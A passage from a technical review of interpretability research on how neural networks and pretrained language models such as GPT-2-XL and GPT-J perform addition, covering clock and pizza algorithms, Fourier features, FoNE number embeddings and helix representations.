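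Yip and colleagues used the integral to calculate a limit on the MLP's error for all inputs at once, in a number of steps that grows in proportion to the number of parameters. This is a harder test than running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, which could confirm that it doubles angles without any understanding of how it works. The function under the integral can't change faster than a known rate, so each rectangle's error can't exceed an amount set by its width and position. Adding up these amounts, with an allowance for imperfect doubling of the phases, gives the limit.

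The limits on the error for the four frequencies were between 0.48 and 0.70, relative to the average size of the integral. An MLP that always output zero would have a relative error of 1, so the limits show that the explanation captures part of the computation, but they are loose. Yip and colleagues ran every input and found that the true relative errors were only 0.03 to 0.05. The limits are much higher because the calculation can't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

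In 100 of the 151 trained networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. The integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

One result seemed to contradict the whole account. Although the main network had fixed attention, the clock's formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza's only 86%. Yip and colleagues resolved this by splitting ReLU into an absolute value and a straight line. The logits produced by the absolute value alone fit the pizza better, at 99% against 85%. The remaining difference comes mainly from the companion circles, which compensate for pairs that lie nearly opposite each other. Their contribution is proportional to

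$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

If the companion has half the weight of the main circle, the factor multiplying the clock's logit becomes $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| - \tfrac12\cos(w(a-b))$. This factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair $(a, b)$, whereas the pizza's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1.

A network that can only average the embeddings can thus produce logits much like a clock's. By the criterion Zhong and colleagues chose, the pattern of the logits, this network would look closer to a clock, even though its internal operation would make it a pizza.

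### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow a single, more general procedure that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these evenly spaced sets is called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both.

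A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so it can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which contain numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles.

With a modulus of 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11/66 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18, which belong to an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, a wave of frequency 11/67 has a period of about 6.09. If it peaks at 0 with a value of 1, it falls slightly with each step of 6, to 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18. An approximate coset consists of the numbers reached by a run of such steps in either direction.

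In their model, a first-layer neuron receives

$$\cos(w(a-s_a)) + \cos(w(b-s_b))$$

and contributes to each answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(w(c-s_a-s_b))$. It responds most when $a$ is near $s_a$ and $b$ is near $s_b$ on the circle, and it then raises the answers near $s_a+s_b$. The neurons for one frequency together favour an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. Other frequencies favour other sets, and the correct answer is the one that scores highly in all of them.

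McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose each frequency contributes a wave of height 1, and the correct answer's score must exceed every wrong answer's by a tenth of the number of frequencies. By their formula, five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of being enough for a modulus of 59, and nine for a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings. Those used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

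The strongest evidence for a shared procedure comes from replacing neurons' inputs with fitted waves. McCracken and colleagues fitted the input to each first-layer neuron with a wave of $a$ plus a wave of $b$. Substituting these fits left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings, including in networks with learned attention. In later layers of transformers, the fits also needed waves of $a+b$.

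Despite an apparent conflict, this may be compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that neurons in their clock network contained products of waves. McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' inputs before the ReLU, and the ReLU itself creates products.

The evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is weaker than the evidence for simple waves. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that their result holds for any sinusoidal neuron. An approximate coset can be any length, so it can include every number for which a wave is positive, about half of them. Knowing a number's residue mod 7, by contrast, rules out six of every seven numbers. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 support the comparison better, because all the architectures favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

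McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits could compute the same features, and they do not claim that clocks and pizzas are identical in detail. They compare their procedure to a standard graph-search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the representations themselves are the same. They compared transformers with fixed or learned attention to two simpler designs. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings before the MLP, and MLP-Concat places them side by side. All the networks performed addition modulo 59.

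They first worked out which shapes a group of neurons with the same frequency could form. If every neuron has the same phase for $a$ as for $b$, the inputs to the neurons depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. Across all pairs of numbers, these sums fill a disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. If the two phases are independent, the inputs preserve both positions separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* uses independent phases in its proof that ReLU networks can add. Neither case can produce the circle that a clock would need at this point, with each pair already at the angle of $a+b$.

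They then tested trained networks in several ways:

- **Principal components.** In a group of neurons from each of the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. MLP-Concat needed four directions of about equal importance.
- **Phases.** For hundreds of trained networks, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ to which each neuron responded most. If a neuron's two phases match, this pair has $a=b$. Neurons in both kinds of transformer clustered near such pairs, while those in MLP-Concat were widely scattered.
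- **Topology.** They estimated Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, its loops and the hollow spaces it encloses. These are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. The first layers of both transformers mostly formed discs, and later layers formed discs or circles.

The clock network's neurons also responded more strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

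This conclusion depends partly on their theorem's assumption that each neuron's input is a wave of $a$ plus a wave of $b$, which excludes the clock's products. The assumption fits most first-layer neurons well, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention also respond to a wave of $a+b$. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that does some of the multiplication.

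They also repeated the two original tests, this time computing gradient symmetricity over all of the roughly 205,000 combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$ instead of a sample of 100. The table shows the maximum mean discrepancy between pairs of designs, which is zero when two sets of results have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more.

| Designs compared | Where neurons respond most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
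|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Fixed attention and MLP-Add | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Add | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Fixed attention and MLP-Concat | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Concat | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

The two transformers are closer to each other than to either MLP on every measure, but their gradient symmetricity still differs considerably. The paper describes the two designs as very close under all metrics, yet its table labels this gap an "extremely strong difference". The individual scores overlap, so neither test can reliably identify which kind of attention a network has.

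### What remains of the distinction

The answer depends on how detailed the description is. Both the clock and the pizza place the two numbers on several circles, find the position of their sum on each circle, and add up the evidence for each answer. To find that position, the clock multiplies coordinates, while the pizza doubles the angle of the midpoint between the two numbers' points.

In trained networks, the clock and the pizza differ mostly in degree. Even with fixed attention, which can't multiply, the MLP's output can resemble a clock's. Learned attention can multiply, but it seems to do only part of the multiplication, even in the network of Nanda and colleagues. The evidence is therefore stronger for a common procedure than for identical circuits.

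Even shared shapes would not show that two networks use the same algorithm, because networks with the same Betti numbers can still compute their next step differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that an individual model must match a proposed algorithm to implement it, but that a match doesn't guarantee that it does. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found that three separately trained transformers all developed rotations suited to modular addition, but notes that models need not use the same frequencies or the same number of them.

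Researchers still use the terms differently. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) lists angle addition, the pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as separate algorithms, whereas *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a framework that unifies the others. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard small transformer as running the clock.

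### Which one does a language model use?

In a language model, the clock and the pizza would differ in how they get from the circles for $a$ and $b$ to the circle for $a+b$. The clock multiplies coordinates, while the pizza doubles the angle of a midpoint. Finding the circles doesn't distinguish the algorithms, because both use all three. Logits that don't depend on $a-b$ don't rule out the pizza either, since companion circles can remove most of that dependence. The distinction may also be less clear in models such as Llama than in small ReLU networks, because gated MLPs can multiply two values directly.

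The decimal periods do suggest a test. If a model added last digits with a pizza at $T = 10$ and a companion circle at $T = 5$, removing the $T = 5$ circle should cause the most errors when the two last digits differ by 5. For example, 7 and 2 are opposite each other on the $T = 10$ circle, so a pizza there would fail. Each step on the $T = 5$ circle covers twice the angle, so both digits lie at 144 degrees. The reverse direction, 324 degrees, is the position of their sum, 9, on the $T = 10$ circle.

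## How does a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL turn Fourier features into a sum?

At NeurIPS 2024, Zhou and colleagues presented the first detailed account of how a pretrained language model uses periodic features to add. They found that some layers of GPT-2-XL estimate the rough size of the answer, while others compute its residues, which determine the last digit.

### The task

The largest number with its own token in GPT-2-XL's vocabulary is 520. Zhou and colleagues therefore added only numbers up to 260, so that every sum fits in one token and the model has to produce it in a single pass. They phrased each problem using one of five randomly chosen templates, such as "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" or "Put together 15 and 93." This gave 27,400 questions for training and 3,420 each for validation and testing.

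They then fine-tuned the pretrained model for 50 passes over the training questions. It answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly, all but about nine.

### From a rough answer to an exact one

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens after each of the 48 layers to follow the calculation. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was rarely the exact answer but often within 10 of it. Later layers corrected the remaining error. The researchers take this as evidence that the model calculates the answer, because a memorized answer should appear all at once at one layer. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a network could also retrieve a memorized answer in stages.

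For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", Zhou and colleagues converted each layer's output into scores for the numbers from 0 to 520. Most MLP layers gave higher scores to numbers near 108, the correct sum, which the researchers call approximation. Nearly all the attention layers and some MLP layers favoured numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by a given number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, the MLP in layer 45 favoured numbers ending in 8, and the attention layer in layer 40 favoured numbers with the same remainders as 108 mod 5 and mod 10.

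A Fourier transform of these scores separates the two patterns. The component with index $k$ has a period of $520/k$. Zhou and colleagues count it as high-frequency if $k$ is at least 50, which means a period of at most 10.4, so $T = 10$ just qualifies. Averaged over the test questions and the last 15 layers, both attention and MLP outputs had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP outputs also had strong low-frequency components, which the attention outputs lacked.

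These peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its number embeddings already have peaks at the same four periods. Multiplying even an arbitrary vector by that matrix would tend to produce scores with some power at those periods. The stronger evidence is that the waves are highest at the right numbers, as when layer 33 favours even numbers for a sum of 108.

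### Five waves that peak at 108

Zhou and colleagues added up the five strongest waves in the model's final scores for 15 + 93, and the total was highest at 108. The table below shows how this can work, using five waves of equal height that all peak at 108. The equal heights and the choice of waves are simplifications.

| Candidate | $T = 520$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 5$ | $T = 2.5$ | $T = 2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
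| 108 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 109 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 110 | 1.000 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.81 |
| 113 | 0.998 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 118 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.99 |
| 208 | 0.355 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.35 |

The four fast waves rule out 109, 110 and 113, but they give 118 and 208 the same score as 108. Only the slow wave separates numbers that end in the same digit. If it peaks anywhere between 103 and 113, 108 scores higher than 98 and 118. The score for 118 is less than 0.01 below the score for 108, so a little noise could change the answer. A real model can widen this margin with a taller slow wave or several slow waves of different periods.

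Zhou and colleagues also tested the model with only one wave kept in the output of every attention and MLP layer. With only the $T = 2$ wave, the model's answer had the correct parity 99.59% of the time. With only the $T = 520$ wave, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they formed a bell curve around the correct one, so the slow wave gives an estimate, as the account predicts.

### Removing one band of frequencies at a time

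To test whether the model depends on both kinds of wave, Zhou and colleagues filtered the outputs of its layers. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Each filter replaces a layer's output $x$ with the closest vector $y$ that contributes nothing to the scores at the unwanted frequencies:

$$\min_y \lVert x-y\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad BFW^U y = 0.$$

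Here $W^U$ is the part of the unembedding matrix that gives the scores for numbers, $F$ is the Fourier transform, and $B$ selects the frequencies to remove. The filter therefore acts on the waves that a layer would add to the output scores. It can miss information that a layer stores in another format for later layers to use.

The table shows the accuracy on the test questions after each removal. Without any filter, it was 99.7%.

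| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the low frequencies does serious damage only in the MLPs, and removing the high frequencies from one type of layer matters mainly in attention. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mostly approximate while attention mostly classifies. The two harmless removals, of low frequencies from attention and high frequencies from the MLPs, also serve as controls. The high band contains more than four times as many waves as the low band, yet removing it from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the damage doesn't depend simply on how many waves are removed.

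The division of labour between attention and the MLPs is not strict, however. Removing the high frequencies from the MLPs alone raises the error rate from 0.26% to 1.9%. Removing them from attention alone raises it by 21 percentage points, and removing them from both raises it by 73. The MLPs must therefore do much of the classification when attention can't.

The errors fit the account well. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs produced wrong answers that were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100. The model still got the last digit right but could no longer distinguish 108 from 118 or 208. Removing high frequencies from attention produced only errors smaller than 6, so the model still got the approximate size right but often got the last digit wrong. Ablations that only disrupted the network in a general way would be unlikely to produce such different errors.

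Zhou and colleagues found the same periodic patterns when they wrote the problems in the form "15,93+". They also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, but its validation accuracy was only 74.58%. Its layers again had peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and another at about 3.3, the third harmonic of a period of 10. They did not report a filtering experiment for multiplication, so it's less clear how much the model relied on these patterns to multiply.

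### What pretraining contributes

The same network can learn to add without high-frequency Fourier features. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its layer outputs had the usual Fourier peaks. The MLP in layer 40 determined the answer almost by itself. All the errors were within 2 of the correct answer, and many were off by one, as expected of a model that only approximates.

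This model's approximation was much more precise than that of the pretrained and fine-tuned model, which got only 27.1% of the answers right without its high frequencies. The pretrained model's low frequencies presumably didn't need to be very precise, because its high frequencies corrected small errors.

Pretraining made a larger difference in GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The model reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pretrained token embeddings, kept them fixed, and trained the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds, and the model learned much faster. Most of its layers also developed peaks at the decimal periods.

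The peaks alone are again weak evidence, because the fixed embeddings also serve as the unembedding matrix. The gain in accuracy is more convincing, but pretrained embeddings also encode non-periodic features, such as approximate size, that could have helped. A more direct test would remove only the periodic part from the embeddings before training the rest of the network.

### Models that nobody fine-tuned for the task

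Fine-tuning might have taught GPT-2-XL a method that pretrained models don't normally use. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) without fine-tuning them. These models couldn't do the task without examples, so each prompt included four solved problems.

GPT-J and Phi-2 both had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the outputs of their last 15 layers. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's, compared with about 10% if the last digits of wrong answers were random. The models usually got the last digit right even when the rest of the answer was wrong. But Zhou and colleagues did not report filtering these models' outputs, so the evidence that they use Fourier features is less direct than for GPT-2-XL. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe these results as preliminary. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) later provided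 causal evidence from another model, reporting that editing Fourier features found on addition problems changed Llama's answers to other questions.

Zhou and colleagues could examine only the answers of closed models, because outside researchers can't inspect those models' activations. All the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2. The researchers hypothesize that these models also depend on Fourier features.

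The inference is weak because other methods produce the same errors. Someone who adds on paper and forgets to carry a 1 from the units column is off by exactly 10. Levy and Geva found similar errors in Llama 3 and attributed them to the model representing each digit separately. The errors show that a model handles the last digit more reliably than the rest, but it could do that without waves.

### The step between the numbers and the waves

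Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their range of numbers is small, and they suggest that other models may use a more complicated strategy. The account also has a larger gap, because the filters show that GPT-2-XL needs waves that peak at the sum, but not how it gets them from the waves for the two numbers.

On the circle for $T = 2$, even numbers have the value 1 and odd numbers have the value −1, and the sum's value is the product of the values of the two numbers being added. For 15 + 93, the product is (−1)(−1) = 1, so the sum is even. No weighted sum of the two values gives the right result for all four combinations of odd and even, so the network must have a nonlinear step somewhere.

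Zhou and colleagues say that attention "performs" modular addition, but their analysis covers only the vectors at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Attention there can also copy results from earlier positions. By the time the model processes the token "93", it has already read "15", so an MLP at that position could compute the parity of the sum. A later attention layer would then only have to copy the parity to the last position. This would look the same in the output scores as attention doing the addition itself.

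The study gives good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses periodic features, but it doesn't identify the algorithm that combines them. The clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a set of separate rules for residues could all produce the waves that the filters remove.

### Building the waves into the embeddings

Fourier features may help models add, so *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) supplies them directly instead of waiting for a model to learn them. Its method, Fourier Number Embedding, replaces every number in a text with the same placeholder token and adds a fixed code for the number's value to that token's embedding.

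The code has two coordinates for each digit, the cosine and sine of the number's position on circles with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For a two-digit number such as 18, it is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 18}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\cdot 18}{10},\ \cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 18}{100},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\cdot 18}{100}\right) \approx (0.31,\ -0.95,\ 0.43,\ 0.90).$$

Smaller periods, such as 1 and 0.1, encode digits after the decimal point. To produce a number, the model outputs the placeholder. For each digit, a separate procedure then compares two entries of the final vector with ten points on a circle, which represent the digits 0 to 9, and picks the best match. The model can therefore produce all the digits of an answer in one pass.

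Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights on arithmetic alone. They compared FoNE with using a token for each digit, using Llama 3.2's tokenizer, and xVal, which multiplies a single learned vector by the number's value. The decimal additions used six-digit numbers with three digits after the decimal point.

| Encoding | Tokens for the longest number in decimal addition | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
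|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 7 | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's tokenizer | 3 | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 1 | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

The difference was larger when training data was scarce. With FoNE, a network with 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy on decimal addition after 6,400 examples, while the digit-based and Llama encodings needed 64 times as many. The FoNE network also did better than a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The paper also reports perfect accuracy on multiplication, but only for three-digit numbers, and some of those runs fell slightly short.

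The FoNE results show that a transformer can learn exact addition from a number's positions on a few circles. They support Zhou and colleagues' interpretation of the GPT-2-small experiment, where the pretrained embeddings contained much besides Fourier features. But FoNE also changes how the model produces its answer, so the Fourier features may not explain all of the improvement.

Other comparisons in the paper suggest that waves are useful but not essential. Zhou and colleagues also wrote the digits directly into the embedding, so that 567 became (5, 6, 7). This reached 99.3% on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after 6. They attribute the gap to normalization, which rescales vectors and so makes 888 and 999 nearly indistinguishable. Rescaling changes a vector's length but not its direction, so it preserves a position on a circle.

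They also varied the periods. Adding circles based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference. Using only circles based on 5 gave 1.55% accuracy on integer addition, as expected, since a circle for $T = 5$ can't distinguish 2 from 7. The first result is more relevant to pretrained models because it shows that the circles for $T = 2$ and $T = 5$ are unnecessary when the one for $T = 10$ is exact. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have them for robustness.

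In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) independently explain why waves suit addition in particular. They show that each circle for the sum depends only on the same circle for the two numbers, as in the clock algorithm, so a network doesn't have to carry digits from one circle to another. For multiplication, they prove that each circle for the product requires information from several circles of both numbers, and that the whole calculation is equivalent to multiplying two polynomials.

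The analysis shows that the clock algorithm would work on FoNE's embeddings, but it doesn't show that the trained networks use it. Their high accuracy doesn't prove that they do, because other algorithms could also give the right answers. A network trained only on arithmetic with exact waves may learn a different algorithm than a model trained on text does.

In the test closest to a natural model, Zhou and colleagues added a simplified version of FoNE to a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They kept the existing tokens and trained the model to use the wave code for each one, with 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. They gave an unmodified copy the same extra training.

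| Task | Unmodified copy | With simplified FoNE |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit addition | 51.35% | 59.00% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 29.60% | 39.90% |
| Five-digit addition | 29.40% | 35.75% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 24.95% | 33.95% |

Both models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test. Arithmetic improved modestly, perhaps because the model's own embeddings were already good. Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect separation of residues mod 2, 5 and 10 in a Llama model of this size. Even with exact waves for every token, the modified model got about 41% of the four-digit additions wrong, so much of the difficulty is probably in combining the numbers, including carrying from one token to the next.

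## Do pretrained models add by combining helices?

Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL did not show how a model gets from the waves for two numbers to the waves for their sum. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed an explanation for models not fine-tuned on arithmetic. In their account, the model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices, combines them into a helix for $a+b$, and converts that helix into an answer. They call this a form of the clock algorithm.

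The experiments tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 addition problems in which both numbers are integers from 0 to 99, so every answer is a single token. The models did poorly when given only "a+b=", so the prompts began with a short instruction, such as "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J then solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three were less accurate on larger numbers.

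The study focuses mostly on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's, although Llama adds more accurately. Each neuron in GPT-J's MLPs applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of the residual stream. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other.

### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer, called layer 0, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for numbers. Across the numbers 0 to 360, the Fourier spectrum had strong low frequencies and clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peak at $T = 2$ disappeared when they included 361, so they treat the spectrum as preliminary. The projection onto the direction of greatest variation was nearly linear in $a$ from 0 to 99 but broke sharply at 100, so GPT-J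 seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

To capture both patterns, they modelled the stream as a generalized helix:

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

Here $h_a^l$ is the residual stream at the token for $a$ just before layer $l$, and $B(a)$ lists the number's position on the line and on each of $k$ circles. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the list for 37 is

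$$B(37) = [37,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.81,\ 0.59,\ -0.31,\ -0.95,\ -0.68,\ 0.73].$$

Each column of the matrix $C$ is a direction in the residual stream, and the entries of $B(a)$ determine how far to move along each one. All numbers share the same $C$, so the fit has no parameters specific to a single number such as 37.

The researchers chose the period of 100 partly by assumption. They were cautious about low frequencies, but chose it because it had a large magnitude in the spectrum and people write numbers in base 10.

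To find $C$, they used PCA to reduce the activations at each layer to 100 dimensions, fitted the coefficients by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full residual stream. Attention only carries information forward, so the vector at the token for $a$ is the same whatever $b$ is. Each layer therefore has only 100 different vectors to fit, and the reduction loses essentially nothing. The columns of $C$ were mostly perpendicular. The main exception was the sine direction for $T = 100$, which resembled the direction of the line.

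### Patching the fitted helix into the model

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, which a good fit alone doesn't show, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted vectors into the model and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. They compared the helix with the actual activation, the first nine principal components, four circles without a line, and a degree-nine polynomial in $a$. They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the rise in the logit at each method's best layer.

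| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| $a$ mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ for $x$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

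For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the actual activation. PCA recovered less with the same number of dimensions, even though its nine directions are the ones along which the activations vary most. The helix's directions therefore matter more for addition than the amount of variation along them would suggest.

The polynomial fails because a polynomial of degree nine can turn at most eight times, while a wave with a period of 10 turns about 20 times between 0 and 99. It can therefore represent a number's approximate size but not its last digit. It still scored 3.09, probably because a vector with the right approximate size raises the logits of both the correct answer and its neighbours. This is a weakness of the measure, since the correct answer's logit can rise without the model choosing that answer.

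The circles without the line did almost as well as the full helix, and the researchers conclude that addition relies mostly on Fourier features. The circle for $T = 100$ already separates all the numbers from 0 to 99, and its sine direction overlaps with the line, so the line contributes little beyond the circles. The patching results are thus much stronger evidence for the circles than for the helical shape.

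Several controls make it unlikely that the fit succeeded merely by being flexible:

- A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, although it had just as many coefficients.
- When the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, it still did better than PCA.
- The result also held at the token for $b$.
- Removing the helix's directions from the stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

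The last of these is the best evidence that GPT-J needs the helix to add, because the helix takes up at most nine of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

Another experiment tested whether the numbers lie on a continuous curve. The researchers fitted a line and a circle of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. The new points fell roughly in the correct positions, with 93 between 89 and 95. The experiment tested only the line and the period-100 circle, not the circles that encode the last digit.

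Layer 0 of GPT-J must add to or sharpen the helical structure in the embeddings, because patching in the helical fits had a much larger effect after that layer than before it.

### Where the helix falls short

On three of the six tasks, the helix did worse than PCA. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that GPT-J's number representations have additional structure, which matters little for addition but more for other tasks.

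To solve $x - a = 0$, the model only has to copy $a$. The helix specifies exactly which number $a$ is, yet it recovered only 68% of the effect of the actual activation. GPT-J may copy a number partly by using features of its token that are unrelated to its value.

Multiplication by 1.5 gave a similar share, 66%. In the division task, the polynomial did as well as the helix, which makes sense because the quotient depends mainly on the size of $a$. For $a$ mod 2, the helix and the circles had a larger effect than the actual activation, perhaps because the fit removes other information that interferes with parity. But all effects in that task were small, so the difference may not mean much.

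### The proposed circuit in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few more heads, convert that helix into logits.

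The patching results above are the evidence for the first step. For the other steps, the researchers fitted helices to the activations at the last token. A helix in $a+b$ alone, with nine coefficients per dimension, worked well, and at some layers it had a larger effect than the first 27 principal components. This helix gives the same vector to all problems with the same sum, such as 37 + 25 and 60 + 2. At those layers, a vector that contains only the sum can therefore reproduce much of the original vector's effect.

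To assign roles to individual components, they separated direct effects from indirect ones. A component affects the answer directly when its output itself changes the logits, and indirectly when later layers use that output. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect. Path patching isolates the direct effect by letting the patched output reach the logits while keeping it from changing anything else.

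#### Attention heads

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of 28 layers. Patching the 20 most influential heads at the last token had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 with two scores. The first measures how confidently a head can be classed as one that copies $a$ and $b$:

$$c_{a,b} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}\right)\times\frac{\text{effect of the helices for } a \text{ and } b}{\text{effect of the helices for } a,\ b \text{ and } a+b}.$$

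The score is high if later layers use the head's output and the helices for $a$ and $b$ are enough to describe it. For example, if 10% of a head's effect is direct and these two helices account for 90% of what all three helices do, its score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second score favours heads that act directly on the logits and whose output fits the helix for $a+b$.

| Type of head | Number | Layers | Attends to | Output |
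|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 11 | 9–14, with two in 16 and 18 | the two numbers | helices for $a$ and $b$, used mostly by later MLPs |
| $a+b$ | 5 | 24–26, with one in 19 | the last token | helix for $a+b$, added to the logits |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | all three positions | all three helices, used by later layers |

They tested the classification by restricting each head to its assigned role. For instance, a head in the first group could output only the fitted helices for $a$ and $b$. The restricted outputs kept almost 80% of the 20 heads' original effect. Since those heads had about 84% of the effect of all 448, the description covers roughly two thirds of what attention contributes. When no heads were classed as mixed, the share of the 20 heads' effect that was kept fell to 70%, so the boundaries between the groups are not sharp.

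Only the mixed heads could help build the helix for $a+b$. The first group of heads moves the two operands, and the second receives a sum that earlier MLPs have computed. The researchers conclude that the MLPs do most of the addition.

#### MLPs

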